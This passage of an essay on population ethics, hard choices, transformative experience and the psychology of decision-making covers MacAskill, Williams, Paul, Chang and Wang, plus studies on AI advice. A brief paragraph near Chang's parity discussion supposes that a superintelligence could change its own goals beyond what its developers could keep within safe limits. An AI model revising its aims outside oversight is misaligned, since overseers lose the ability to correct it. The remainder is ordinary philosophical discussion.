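The total view breaks the fifth condition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh anything, and the average view breaks the fourth. Simon Knutsson rejects an assumption behind most of the theorems, that making happy people happier can make up for somebody else's suffering. He thinks such trades would be immoral, so the theorems don't threaten his view. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel, 2015) offers a version of the total view that avoids the repugnant conclusion and gives up the idea that all value can be measured on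 a single numerical scale.

### The saturation view

William MacAskill objects instead that, on almost every existing theory, the best use of fixed resources would be to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as possible. He thinks a varied world would be better. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he proposes a theory, developed partly with Tarsney, in which further copies of the same experience add less and less value.

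In a toy version, possible experiences fall into nine regions. A region with an amount x of happiness contributes x ÷ (x + 1), so no region contributes more than 1 and no world can be worth more than 9. An excellent experience also adds something to neighbouring regions, but a world of copies of a single experience is always worth less than 6, however many copies there are. Barely good experiences all belong to one region and add nothing to the others, so a world of potatoes and Muzak is worth less than 1.

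This theory blocks the argument for the repugnant conclusion by rejecting the principles behind both steps. Under the theory, adding happy people or spreading welfare more equally can make a world worse if the world becomes less varied. MacAskill keeps both principles only for cases where the kinds of experience stay the same. He also has to give up Arrhenius's third condition, because once a world is close to the limit, no fixed benefit can make much difference.

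The limit avoids fanaticism and explains when to stop trading with the devil, which is when the extra years could contain only near-copies of what the prize already includes. But if the same rule applies to bad experiences, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of some kind, it could be better to add any amount more of it, along with one barely good life, than to do nothing. MacAskill calls his view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Counting suffering without a limit would fix this, but it would bring fanaticism back. We might then have to accept an enormous amount of certain suffering to avoid a minuscule chance of even more.

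### Accept the conclusion or reject a premise?

Someone who finds every premise of such an argument convincing can accept its conclusion. Wilkinson does this with fanaticism, and some philosophers have defended the repugnant conclusion in the same way. If they are right, the choice that seems monstrous is correct and our reaction to it is mistaken, so there is no gap between the logically correct choice and the right one.

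Others treat the conclusion as evidence that a premise is false, which is just as logical. Field's principle about doubt shows how strong this evidence can be. The argument for Z has three premises, one for each of its two steps and one for transitivity. If Ruth is 95% sure that Z is not better than A, her doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 95%, so there must be at least one premise she is no more than about 68% sure of.

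Reflective equilibrium lets us revise our principles as well as our judgements. John Rawls, who named the method, started from judgements that people make calmly and without a personal stake. MacAskill uses the method openly. He thinks that barely good lives can add only limited value, partly because he finds it repugnant that enough of them could be better than a large population of excellent lives (the "repugnant conclusion").

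Peter Singer and other critics object that this method protects prejudice. Many of our moral reactions may come from discarded religions or from customs that once suited our ancestors. If these reactions can overturn a principle, we may never find out that they are wrong. By this method, a slave owner in 1800 who was appalled by the idea of freeing his slaves could have dropped the premise that everybody's interests count equally.

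Norman Daniels's account of "wide" reflective equilibrium provides a good reply, because it requires moral judgements to fit with what we know about psychology, history and society, including where the judgements came from. The slave owner's horror fits poorly with that knowledge, since he was getting rich from slavery and believed falsehoods about the people he owned. Critics also rely on intuition, because the premise that everybody counts equally is itself a moral judgement. However, the reply doesn't show that the method always works, since a bigot whose beliefs about psychology and history were as distorted as his moral judgements could also reach an equilibrium.

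The same test raises doubts about our reactions to fanaticism and the repugnant conclusion, because nobody can picture 10²⁴ people. But nobody can picture the difference between 10⁹⁹⁹ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years of life either, and the argument for taking every trade relies on our sense that this difference is worth a 1% cut in the chance of getting those years. So large numbers are a reason to trust both intuitions less, but they don't show which one to give up.

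### What a superintelligence could do about a theorem

Arrhenius's theorem applies to every reasoner. If a superintelligence announced a ranking of populations that met all five conditions and the theorem's other assumptions, it would have made a mistake or changed what the conditions mean. The same would be true if it announced a theory that avoided all three of fanaticism, timidity and intransitivity.

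A superintelligence might still work out which condition we should give up. It could discover that a condition seems compelling only because we overlook something, as MacAskill thinks we have overlooked variety. Current AI systems already help with this kind of work, and he credits long exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for some of his ideas. But even with a better argument for giving up a condition, we would have to give it up. Whether a superintelligence would reach the right view is a separate question.

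If it remained even slightly unsure, it could face fanaticism again. Suppose it is 99.9% confident in a theory that limits how good things can be, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the total view. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and maximise expected utility across the theories we take seriously. On this approach, the overall utility of an outcome could be

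u = 0.999 × u(limited) + 0.001 × u(total)

once both theories are on a common scale. The second term has no upper limit, so neither does the sum, and a big enough prize will outweigh any certain good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that the same happens with any positive weights, however small. The superintelligence could avoid this by acting only on the theory it thinks most likely to be true. But if it were 51% confident in one theory and 49% in another, it would then have to ignore the second completely, even when the first saw little difference between the options and the second saw a catastrophe.

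## Can the best-supported choice be wrong for the person who must live with it?

Arrhenius's conditions for ranking populations don't mention who is choosing. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that some moral theories also ignore who is choosing in everyday decisions, and go wrong because of it. Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by total well-being, counting everyone's equally.

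### George and Jim

George has a new PhD in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons, but if he refuses the post, it will go to another man, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

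Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners beg him to accept.

Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought the first answer was wrong and the second was probably right, but he objected to how utilitarianism reaches both. Under utilitarianism, Jim would be responsible for the twenty deaths if he refused, because he could have prevented them. Williams accepted that Pedro's killings would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but he denied that Jim would be making Pedro shoot. Pedro has his own intentions, and comparing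 only the numbers of deaths leaves out the difference between what Jim does and what Pedro does.

Williams allowed that people should often give up what they want when doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. But he thought commitments were different from tastes. A commitment is a project that a person takes seriously "at the deepest level, as what his life is about", such as a cause, a career or another person. Suppose George has built his life around opposing these weapons. Under utilitarianism, he should treat this commitment as one satisfaction among many, and drop it because another chemist happens to be zealous. Williams thought this demand absurd. George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams called that an attack on his integrity.

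A utilitarian could reply that George's misery in the job should be included in the sum and might change the result. Williams had a good answer to this. If taking the job is best before we count George's distress, then by utilitarian standards his distress is irrational. But if irrational distress counts, then in a country where most people can't bear the sight of a harmless minority, the sum could favour removing the minority. A utilitarian who refuses to count the majority's discomfort because it is irrational should refuse to count George's as well. In any case, George sees his reluctance as a judgment that the work is wrong, rather than as an unpleasant feeling.

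But integrity alone can't settle what George should do. A man who has built his life around a hateful cause would also lose his integrity if he gave it up, and he should still give it up. Any plausible morality sometimes requires people to act against their deepest commitments, as Williams seems to accept in Jim's case. Still, his argument makes it plausible that it matters whether George himself does the research. If so, the utilitarian argument about George is valid but has a false premise, that only the total matters.

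### One thought too many

In a later essay, Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person in equal danger, but not both. A philosopher might defend saving his wife on the grounds that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams replied that the wife might have hoped his only thought would be that she was his wife, and that anything further is "one thought too many". *The Alienation Objection*, written from a utilitarian perspective, describes the wider charge that a single overriding desire for the greater good would alienate us from our loved ones and our own projects.

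Railton (1984) gives the best-known reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He begins with John, who seems a model husband. When a friend praises his devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help where they are well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this.

Juan is equally devoted to his wife, Linda, but when a friend asks him why, he says he loves her. The friend asks about all the needier people Juan could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if they were always asking who needed them most. He doesn't look after Linda to improve the world, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

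Railton uses the two husbands to separate two views. Under subjective consequentialism, we should decide what to do by working out which act would do the most good. Under objective consequentialism, the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however we choose it. A "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the second view and uses whatever ways of thinking lead to the best life by that standard. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player wins more often once he learns to love the game itself, and he can still admit to himself that he wants to win.

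This reply explains how a consequentialist can love his wife for her own sake. But Railton has to concede that careful consequentialist reasoning is often a bad way to achieve consequentialist aims, and that the best character a person could have will sometimes lead him to act wrongly. Someone who always helps at once in an emergency will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. It may still be best for him to be like that, because people who stop to calculate would get emergencies wrong more often. Like Parfit, Railton says that the harmful act is still wrong, rather than counting an act as right whenever it comes from the best character.

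Railton has an answer for John but not for George. The best character for a chemist might well include a firm refusal to work on weapons, even when someone makes a clever offer. George would then be the person consequentialists should want him to be. But if taking the job would have done the most good, they would still have to say he was wrong to refuse it.

Railton's answer may not be enough for Linda either. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, such as when someone would leave, so changing a consequentialist's motives doesn't remove the problem. Juan's marriage still depends on being morally defensible. Railton had already argued that a commitment can be real without being unconditional. A father, for example, can be devoted to his wife and his child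 for their own sakes, even though he can't put both first. This seems right if Juan would leave only if his marriage were doing terrible harm, but it is less reassuring if he would leave because he could do slightly more good as a bachelor.

### Becoming someone else

George at least knows what he cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that change what people care about in ways they can't imagine beforehand. Suppose you have one chance to become a vampire, and you could never change back. The bite is painless, you would be strong and immortal, and you wouldn't have to hurt anyone. All your friends have done it, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that a human can't understand what it is like.

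Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She calls such events transformative experiences, meaning they teach us something we couldn't have known beforehand and change what we want. Each part creates a different problem, and either can occur without the other. Someone who has never eaten a durian can't know what it tastes like, but eating one won't change her values. A pill that made Ruth love golf would change what she wants, but she may have played golf before and already know what it is like.

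Ruth's problem resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Similarly, Ruth could read every study of parenthood and still not know what having a child would be like for her. Paul argues that we are supposed to make such choices by imagining each life and judging how much we would value it. If Ruth can't imagine one of the lives, she can't give it a value or calculate its expected utility.

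Several philosophers have replied that Ruth doesn't need to imagine it, because she can ask parents or look at statistics. Richard Pettigrew suggests treating the unknown value as one more thing that she is uncertain about. Suppose that being childless has a value of 70 for Ruth. She finds that among people very like her, a fraction p value life as a parent at 90, and the rest value it at 30. Then

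EU(child) = p × 90 + (1 − p) × 30 = 30 + 60p

This is more than 70 if p is above two-thirds. Ruth can therefore make a rational choice without knowing what parenthood is like, much as a patient can choose an operation she has never had.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets strangers' reports replace her own view of her future. Paul thinks Ruth should instead ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become. That is a sensible question, but curiosity seems a poor reason to ignore good evidence that people like Ruth usually regret the choice. So the statistical reply succeeds against the claim that Ruth can't choose rationally by the usual standard.

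### Whose preferences count?

Better statistics wouldn't solve the second problem. Suppose that Ruth knows for certain how she would value each life:

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 40 | 70 |
| Ruth as a parent | 90 | 50 |
| Ruth if she stays childless | 40 | 70 |

Whether or not she has a child, she will be glad of her choice. She knows everything about her future, but she still needs to know which of these preferences to act on. By the usual standard in decision theory, she should act on her current preferences, which would rule out having a child. But she would have to live that life as a parent, and it seems odd to ignore the opinion she would then have of it.

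Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average of the values that a person's different selves give to a life. If Ruth's present self has weight w and her future self has the rest, then

V(child) = w × 40 + (1 − w) × 90 = 90 − 50w

V(no child) = w × 70 + (1 − w) × 70 = 70

Ruth should have the child if w is below 0.4. If her present and future selves count equally, the child scores 65 and she should stay childless. The method assumes that we can measure the values of different selves on a common scale, and Pettigrew defends this assumption. But he doesn't think rationality picks out a single correct set of weights, and Ruth's choice depends on the weights.

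If we give the future self too much weight, we get strange advice. Suppose a pill would make Ruth spend her life happily counting blades of grass. She now values that life at 10, but afterwards she would value it at 100. If her present self has a weight of 0.3 and her future self 0.7, the pill scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73, so she should swallow it. We could avoid this by giving less weight to future selves who have little in common with her, but the parent she would become might have little in common with her too.

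The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks we can rely on other people's testimony about transformative experiences, but she warns against reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably come to love the child and be glad it was born, even if she should have waited. The vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence for a similar reason. It might just be an effect of the bite, in which case they would praise being vampires whether or not it was good for them.

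### Options that are on a par

During the German occupation of France, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who had nobody else. The student knew he could help her, but if he left to fight, he might never reach England or might spend the war filling in forms. Sartre found no moral rule that would settle it. Loving his neighbour could mean staying with his mother or joining the fighters, and a rule against using people merely as means could seem to count against either choice. Sartre told the student that he was free and would have to choose.

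With better information, the student would have known whether he would reach England. But Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would still have been hard if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. On this view, the difficulty lies in how the two values compare.

The usual support for this claim is the small-improvement argument. Suppose Ruth, before she became an accountant, had to choose between careers in commercial law and philosophy, and knew how each would go.

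1. Neither career is better for Ruth than the other.
2. The legal career would be slightly better with an extra £1,000 a year.
3. If the two careers were equally good, the legal career with an extra £1,000 a year would be better than the philosophical one.
4. The legal career with an extra £1,000 a year isn't better than the philosophical one.
5. Therefore the two careers aren't equally good.

If the argument is sound, neither career is better, but they aren't equal either. No utility function can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Ruth gives both careers 70 and the pay rise adds anything to law's score, law scores higher. Calculating expected utility means assuming that such cases never arise.

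The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways in which two options can compare. To use her term from *Human in the Loop!*, the two careers are "on a par", meaning that they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She denies that they are incomparable, and one of her arguments compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Mozart is clearly better than a terrible painter whom she calls Talentlessi. A series of imaginary painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

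Arguments from many small steps can mislead, however. A similar argument concludes that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. This suggests one rival to Chang's view, that "better career" is vague in the way "bald" is. John Broome has defended a view of this kind. On this view, "better" can be made precise in several acceptable ways. Law is better on some of them and philosophy on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that law is better.

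Another rival view is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Suppose you can't tell which of two large jars contains more coins. If somebody adds a coin to the first jar, you still can't tell, but this doesn't show that there is no fact about which has more. Similarly, an extra £1,000 might make law better even if Ruth can't see that it does. Wang describes this as a minority position and rejects it, because the student's choice seems hard even with perfect predictions. But perfect predictions about the war and his mother wouldn't tell the student how much each should matter. The fourth premise of the small-improvement argument is therefore less secure than it looks. It claims that the better-paid career isn't better, but we may only be entitled to say that we can't see that it is.

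### Commit or drift

Chang also said, in a talk reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025), that people either commit or drift when options are on a par. Suppose Harry is on a par with Tom and Dick. Someone can drift into a relationship with Harry because it is convenient, or she can commit to him, which Chang thinks makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang explains that when objective reasons run out, a commitment can create a new reason that comes from the person's own will.

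This resembles the bootstrapping problem in the poisoner case. Chang can answer that a commitment creates reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the matter, and the reasons against murder do settle it. A better objection is that if we can create a reason at will, it seems we can also remove it at will. If Ruth commits to philosophy on Monday and regrets it on Tuesday, it isn't obvious why Monday's commitment should still count. Chang would presumably say that committing to an option takes more than a passing decision.

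She also holds that in a hard choice, the way the options compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin. This is plausible for Sartre's student but harder to believe about small choices. In the Cherwell interview, she applies the idea to chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, where tossing a coin seems fine. Wang agrees with her about the student but thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

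### What better predictions could settle

A superintelligence could probably have told Sartre's student whether he would reach England. It might also predict how Ruth would feel as a parent much more accurately than a survey could. If it could let her experience parenthood in advance, it would solve Paul's first problem too, though a preview vivid enough to be accurate might change what she wanted before she chose. Some philosophers go further and say that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would advise.

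But if Ruth already knows every number in the table of her preferences, the superintelligence has nothing left to predict. It could calculate that she should have the child if w is below 0.4. To tell her what w should be, it would need a reason to favour one of her selves over the other. It could not get that reason by asking them, since each would prefer her own life. There may be a true principle about how much future selves should count, and a superintelligence might find it, but that would be a discovery about value rather than about Ruth's future.

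How much a superintelligence could help Ruth choose between the two careers depends on who is right about parity. If one career is better and we just can't tell which, it might work out the answer. If "better" is vague, there is no answer to find, and it could only tell her that several rankings are acceptable. If Chang is right, there is no answer until Ruth commits to one career, so a superintelligence that called law slightly better before then would be wrong, however much it knew about her.

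A machine might still predict which career Ruth would commit to. Chang accepts this, according to Cheng, but argues that a prediction can't replace the commitment. In the Cherwell interview, she compares relying on machines to letting your parents choose your job, your city and your spouse. They may choose well and rationally, but you would become the person they wanted you to be. On Chang's view, Ruth's new reason comes from committing to philosophy, so she wouldn't have it if a machine enrolled her because it predicted she would commit.

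Sartre remarked that people usually know what sort of advice an adviser will give, so they already commit themselves when they choose whom to ask. The student could have gone to a priest who supported the Resistance or to one who supported the occupiers. Similarly, someone who consults a machine that always ranks the options has in effect already decided to treat them as rankable.

### Should machines hand hard choices back?

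Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and return them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which she and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simplified versions of such systems. In recruitment, for example, a program would rank job applicants where it could. When two were on a par, it would ask the hiring committee what mattered most and use the answer in later decisions. The team is also working on an app to help people recognise their own hard choices and think about what they could commit to.

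Wang explains why ordinary AI agents can't do this yet. Most of them weigh their aims and add up the scores. A self-driving car, for instance, may combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score and take the path that scores best. This method always produces a winner or an exact tie. Another method lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without becoming worse in another, but being on this list doesn't make a choice hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect, yet the choice between them is easy. Wang calls this the identification problem.

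Signs of hesitation don't show whether two options are incomparable. If a system gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, the options might be incomparable or equally good, or the system might lack information. Human behaviour is ambiguous too. Someone who flies to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by thinking it over.

Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each a permissible way to balance its aims, and treating a choice as hard when the sets rank the options differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 for cost and 8 for architecture. A small discount would raise Lisbon's score for cost to 8.5.

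| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The three sets of weights rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, and they still do after the discount, as the small-improvement argument requires. If Lisbon scored 10 for cost, all three would rank it higher and the choice would be easy. The agent could therefore identify some hard choices. However, somebody has to decide that a weight of 0.4 is permissible and 0.3 isn't, and that boundary may be as hard to justify as a single weight. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test it.

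Large language models are a more difficult case, because they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang argues that they are only playing the role of a decision-maker, since they predict text and have no stake in whether anybody enjoys Lisbon. He adds that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has recognised incomparability. This second argument is less convincing, because we can't infer incomparability from people's behaviour alone either. We learn that they find a choice hard largely because they tell us. A model that reliably identified which of Ruth's choices were hard would be useful to her, whether or not it was making a choice of its own.

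Handing a hard choice back to a person isn't always sensible. Wang points out that a moving car can't ask its passenger how to divide a risk between two cyclists. Handing the choice back works better when there is time, as in a study he describes by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance but increases transport time and risk. The researchers identified the policies that were worse than others in every respect and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

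When no person can step in, an agent could choose at random, or it could try to reconsider its aims until it prefers one option, as Wang thinks Sartre's student might have done. Wang calls the difficulty of doing this the resolution problem. Some systems already adjust their own goals to a limited extent, but they follow rules that people wrote for human purposes, and Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its aims as freely as a person can.

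A superintelligence might be able to resolve its own hard choices by deciding what to care about. But it could then change its own goals, and its developers might not be able to keep those changes within safe limits. This ability also wouldn't help Ruth choose a career, because the machine would still not have decided what she should care about.

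## Do people choose better for themselves when they, or a machine, reason it out?

In 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley had to decide whether to leave Leeds and become Lord Shelburne's librarian. Benjamin Franklin told him to spend three or four days listing the reasons for and against in two columns, then see which side was stronger. Priestley took the post after almost six months of thought. The story comes from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

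We can't know how Priestley would have fared if he had chosen in 1772 to stay in Leeds, but psychologists can ask one group of people to reason about a choice, leave another group alone, and compare the results.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which 49 students rated five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The correlation between students' ratings and those of trained tasters, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed the jams and only 0.11 for those who had. In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course both agreed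 less with expert opinion than the control group did.

Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons makes people focus on the wrong things. It is easy to say that a jam is lumpy, but much harder to say what makes it delicious. Someone who has to give reasons will give the ones she can put into words, and may then change her opinion to fit them. If Ruth made a list like Priestley's, she would certainly include the £52,000 salary, but she might leave out something as important as what makes her feel at home in Leeds, even if her reasoning were faultless.

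In the MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks question this finding because most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been relying on confused memories. Five students who wrote their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to prove much. It also isn't clear that preferring a different jam from the experts is a mistake.

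Wilson raised this last problem himself. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) instead used people's happiness with their choice as the standard. The experimenters showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster. Every student then picked one to take home, with nobody watching.

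In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) took the Monet or the Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had analysed their reasons, 14 (64%) did so, and the rest took a cat or the balloon. About 25 days later, the experimenters phoned to ask whether the students still had their posters, had hung them up and planned to keep them, how much they liked them, and what price they would sell them for. On a combined score with an average of zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the group that had analysed their reasons scored −0.26.

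Just before choosing, the two groups had liked their favourite posters about equally. Wilson and colleagues therefore think that giving reasons changed the students' tastes only temporarily. But among the students who took a Monet or a Van Gogh, those who gave reasons were less satisfied than the controls, scoring −0.10 against 0.23. The groups are too small for this to be conclusive, but listing a painting's faults may make people enjoy it less even when it is the right one for them. If so, lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a worse choice.

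### Looking for the best job

A choice of career has higher stakes than a choice of poster. In the autumn of 2001, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, began following 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs. A questionnaire measured how far each student was a "maximiser", who searches for the best option, or a "satisficer", who stops at the first one that is good enough. The results depended on the measure of success:

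| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job, out of 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings about it, out of 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximisers earned 20% more and felt worse about it. The study doesn't show that trying hard to choose well made anyone unhappy, though people sometimes use it as a warning against trying too hard. Nobody assigned the students to be maximisers, and discontented people may search longer and enjoy less. One item on the questionnaire asked whether people had trouble finding clothes they really loved, and an unhappy person might agree with that however they shop. Only 56% of the students answered the final survey, and the analyses of salary and satisfaction included little more than a hundred people.

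Iyengar and colleagues also found that they could statistically explain the maximisers' lower satisfaction by how often the students fantasised about other jobs and how much they wished they had pursued more options. So the job may have been a good choice, and the disappointment may have come from thinking about the other jobs. If Ruth could hand the search to somebody else, she might get the higher salary with less regret, as long as she didn't see the whole list.

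### Patients who reason well and decide badly

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests. In the laboratory he could think of several ways to handle an awkward social situation and foresee their consequences, but at the end of one session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. After his operation he lost his job, went bankrupt in a foolish business venture and was divorced twice.

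Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and even the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed immediately. Most people would have picked a date much sooner, because the choice wasn't worth that much time.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues designed a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to study the problem. Players choose cards from four decks without knowing what the decks contain:

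| Decks | Win on each card | Losses over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually move to C and D after a while, but patients like Elliot tend to keep choosing from A and B. In a 1997 experiment, three of the six patients could say which decks were bad and still chose them. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before picking from a bad deck, and they made good choices before they could explain why. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options before they work anything out, and that the patients lack this guidance.

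In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with healthy players and asked them much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the wins and losses to explain their choices. So the experiment gives little reason to think that they relied on bodily knowledge they weren't aware of. The players also reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it, which suggests that people without brain damage can also fail to act on what they know.

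There is also a simpler explanation for the patients' choices. They may have trouble giving up an option that used to pay, whatever they feel about it. Decks A and B pay well at first, so players have to change their minds once the big losses arrive. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people. Elliot's ruined life is still an example of good reasoning and bad choices, but the card game no longer clearly shows that a lack of emotion was the cause.

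### Is it better not to think?

Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues drew a stronger lesson from research like the jam study. They proposed that the unconscious mind can weigh more information than conscious thought can, so people facing a complicated choice should look at the facts and then do something else before deciding. In their best-known experiment, volunteers read a long series of facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars, which is no better than picking at random.

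Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker failed to confirm it in a test of 98 Australian students and found little evidence for it in 17 experiments combined. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) then failed to find it under conditions that were supposed to favour it.

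A much larger test followed in *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015), in which 399 students made one choice after deliberating and another after a word-search puzzle. The best car or apartment had nine good features out of twelve, the middle two had six each and the worst had three. The experimenters again used the conditions that supporters of the theory had recommended, and distraction again gave no advantage. When they combined the earlier research, they found positive results only in studies with small samples.

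That should also make us cautious about the jam and poster experiments, which had 49 and 43 participants. It may well be true that analysing reasons can distort a preference, but it would be rash to make major life changes based on these experiments.

Newell and Shanks describe a further problem with the car experiments. The experimenters often decided which car was best by counting its good features, so a cupholder mattered as much as fuel economy. When researchers asked people how much each feature mattered to them, they found that most had chosen the car that suited their own priorities, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once. So some of the choices that the experimenters rated as bad suited the people who made them.

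### Do good reasoners have better lives?

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff looked for an answer outside the laboratory. In a study published in 2007, they gave 360 adults seven kinds of decision-making task. Some tested whether people gave the same answer to a question worded in two ways, or whether their estimates of different risks were consistent. Others tested whether people could apply a rule for choosing between products, or whether they would stick with a bad choice because they had already spent money on it.

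The participants also said which of a long list of misfortunes had happened to them, from buying clothes they never wore to going bankrupt. People with higher scores reported fewer misfortunes, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background. This is evidence that careful reasoning helps, although people may misremember their past and some bankruptcies are just bad luck. People who described themselves as maximisers reported *more* misfortunes, so wanting the best option evidently doesn't make someone good at finding it.

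Several of the tasks measured consistency, but coherence may not be why people with higher scores fare better. The overall score also reflects skill with rules and knowledge of the world, and either of these could explain the link. In 2016, Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that people who break the rules of coherence end up poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found very little. In theory, people whose preferences form a loop, like the computer buyer's, can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, but in practice they seem to keep most of their money.

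Few studies had looked for these costs, so they may exist unmeasured. Still, anyone who claims that incoherent people harm themselves should be able to point to the harm. The finding also fits Kolodny's view that following the evidence matters and coherence for its own sake doesn't. Ruth would probably gain more from checking the London firm's accounts than from making all her preferences consistent.

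### Taking a chatbot's advice

People now often ask a machine to do the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested what happens when they do, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group spent the time talking to the same model about hobbies and interests.

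Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave tips about hobbies, 59.5% said so. People followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes about as often as other advice, and even among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% acted on what they were told. Overall, the rate was 77.7% when the model had personal details about the user, compared with 73.6% when it didn't.

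The advice doesn't seem to have made people any happier than talking about hobbies did. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score and measured how it changed:

| Time of measurement | Advice group compared with hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

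Talking about hobbies briefly made people feel better, while talking about their problems didn't. By the second measurement the difference had gone, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend to follow advice and would have felt better without it.

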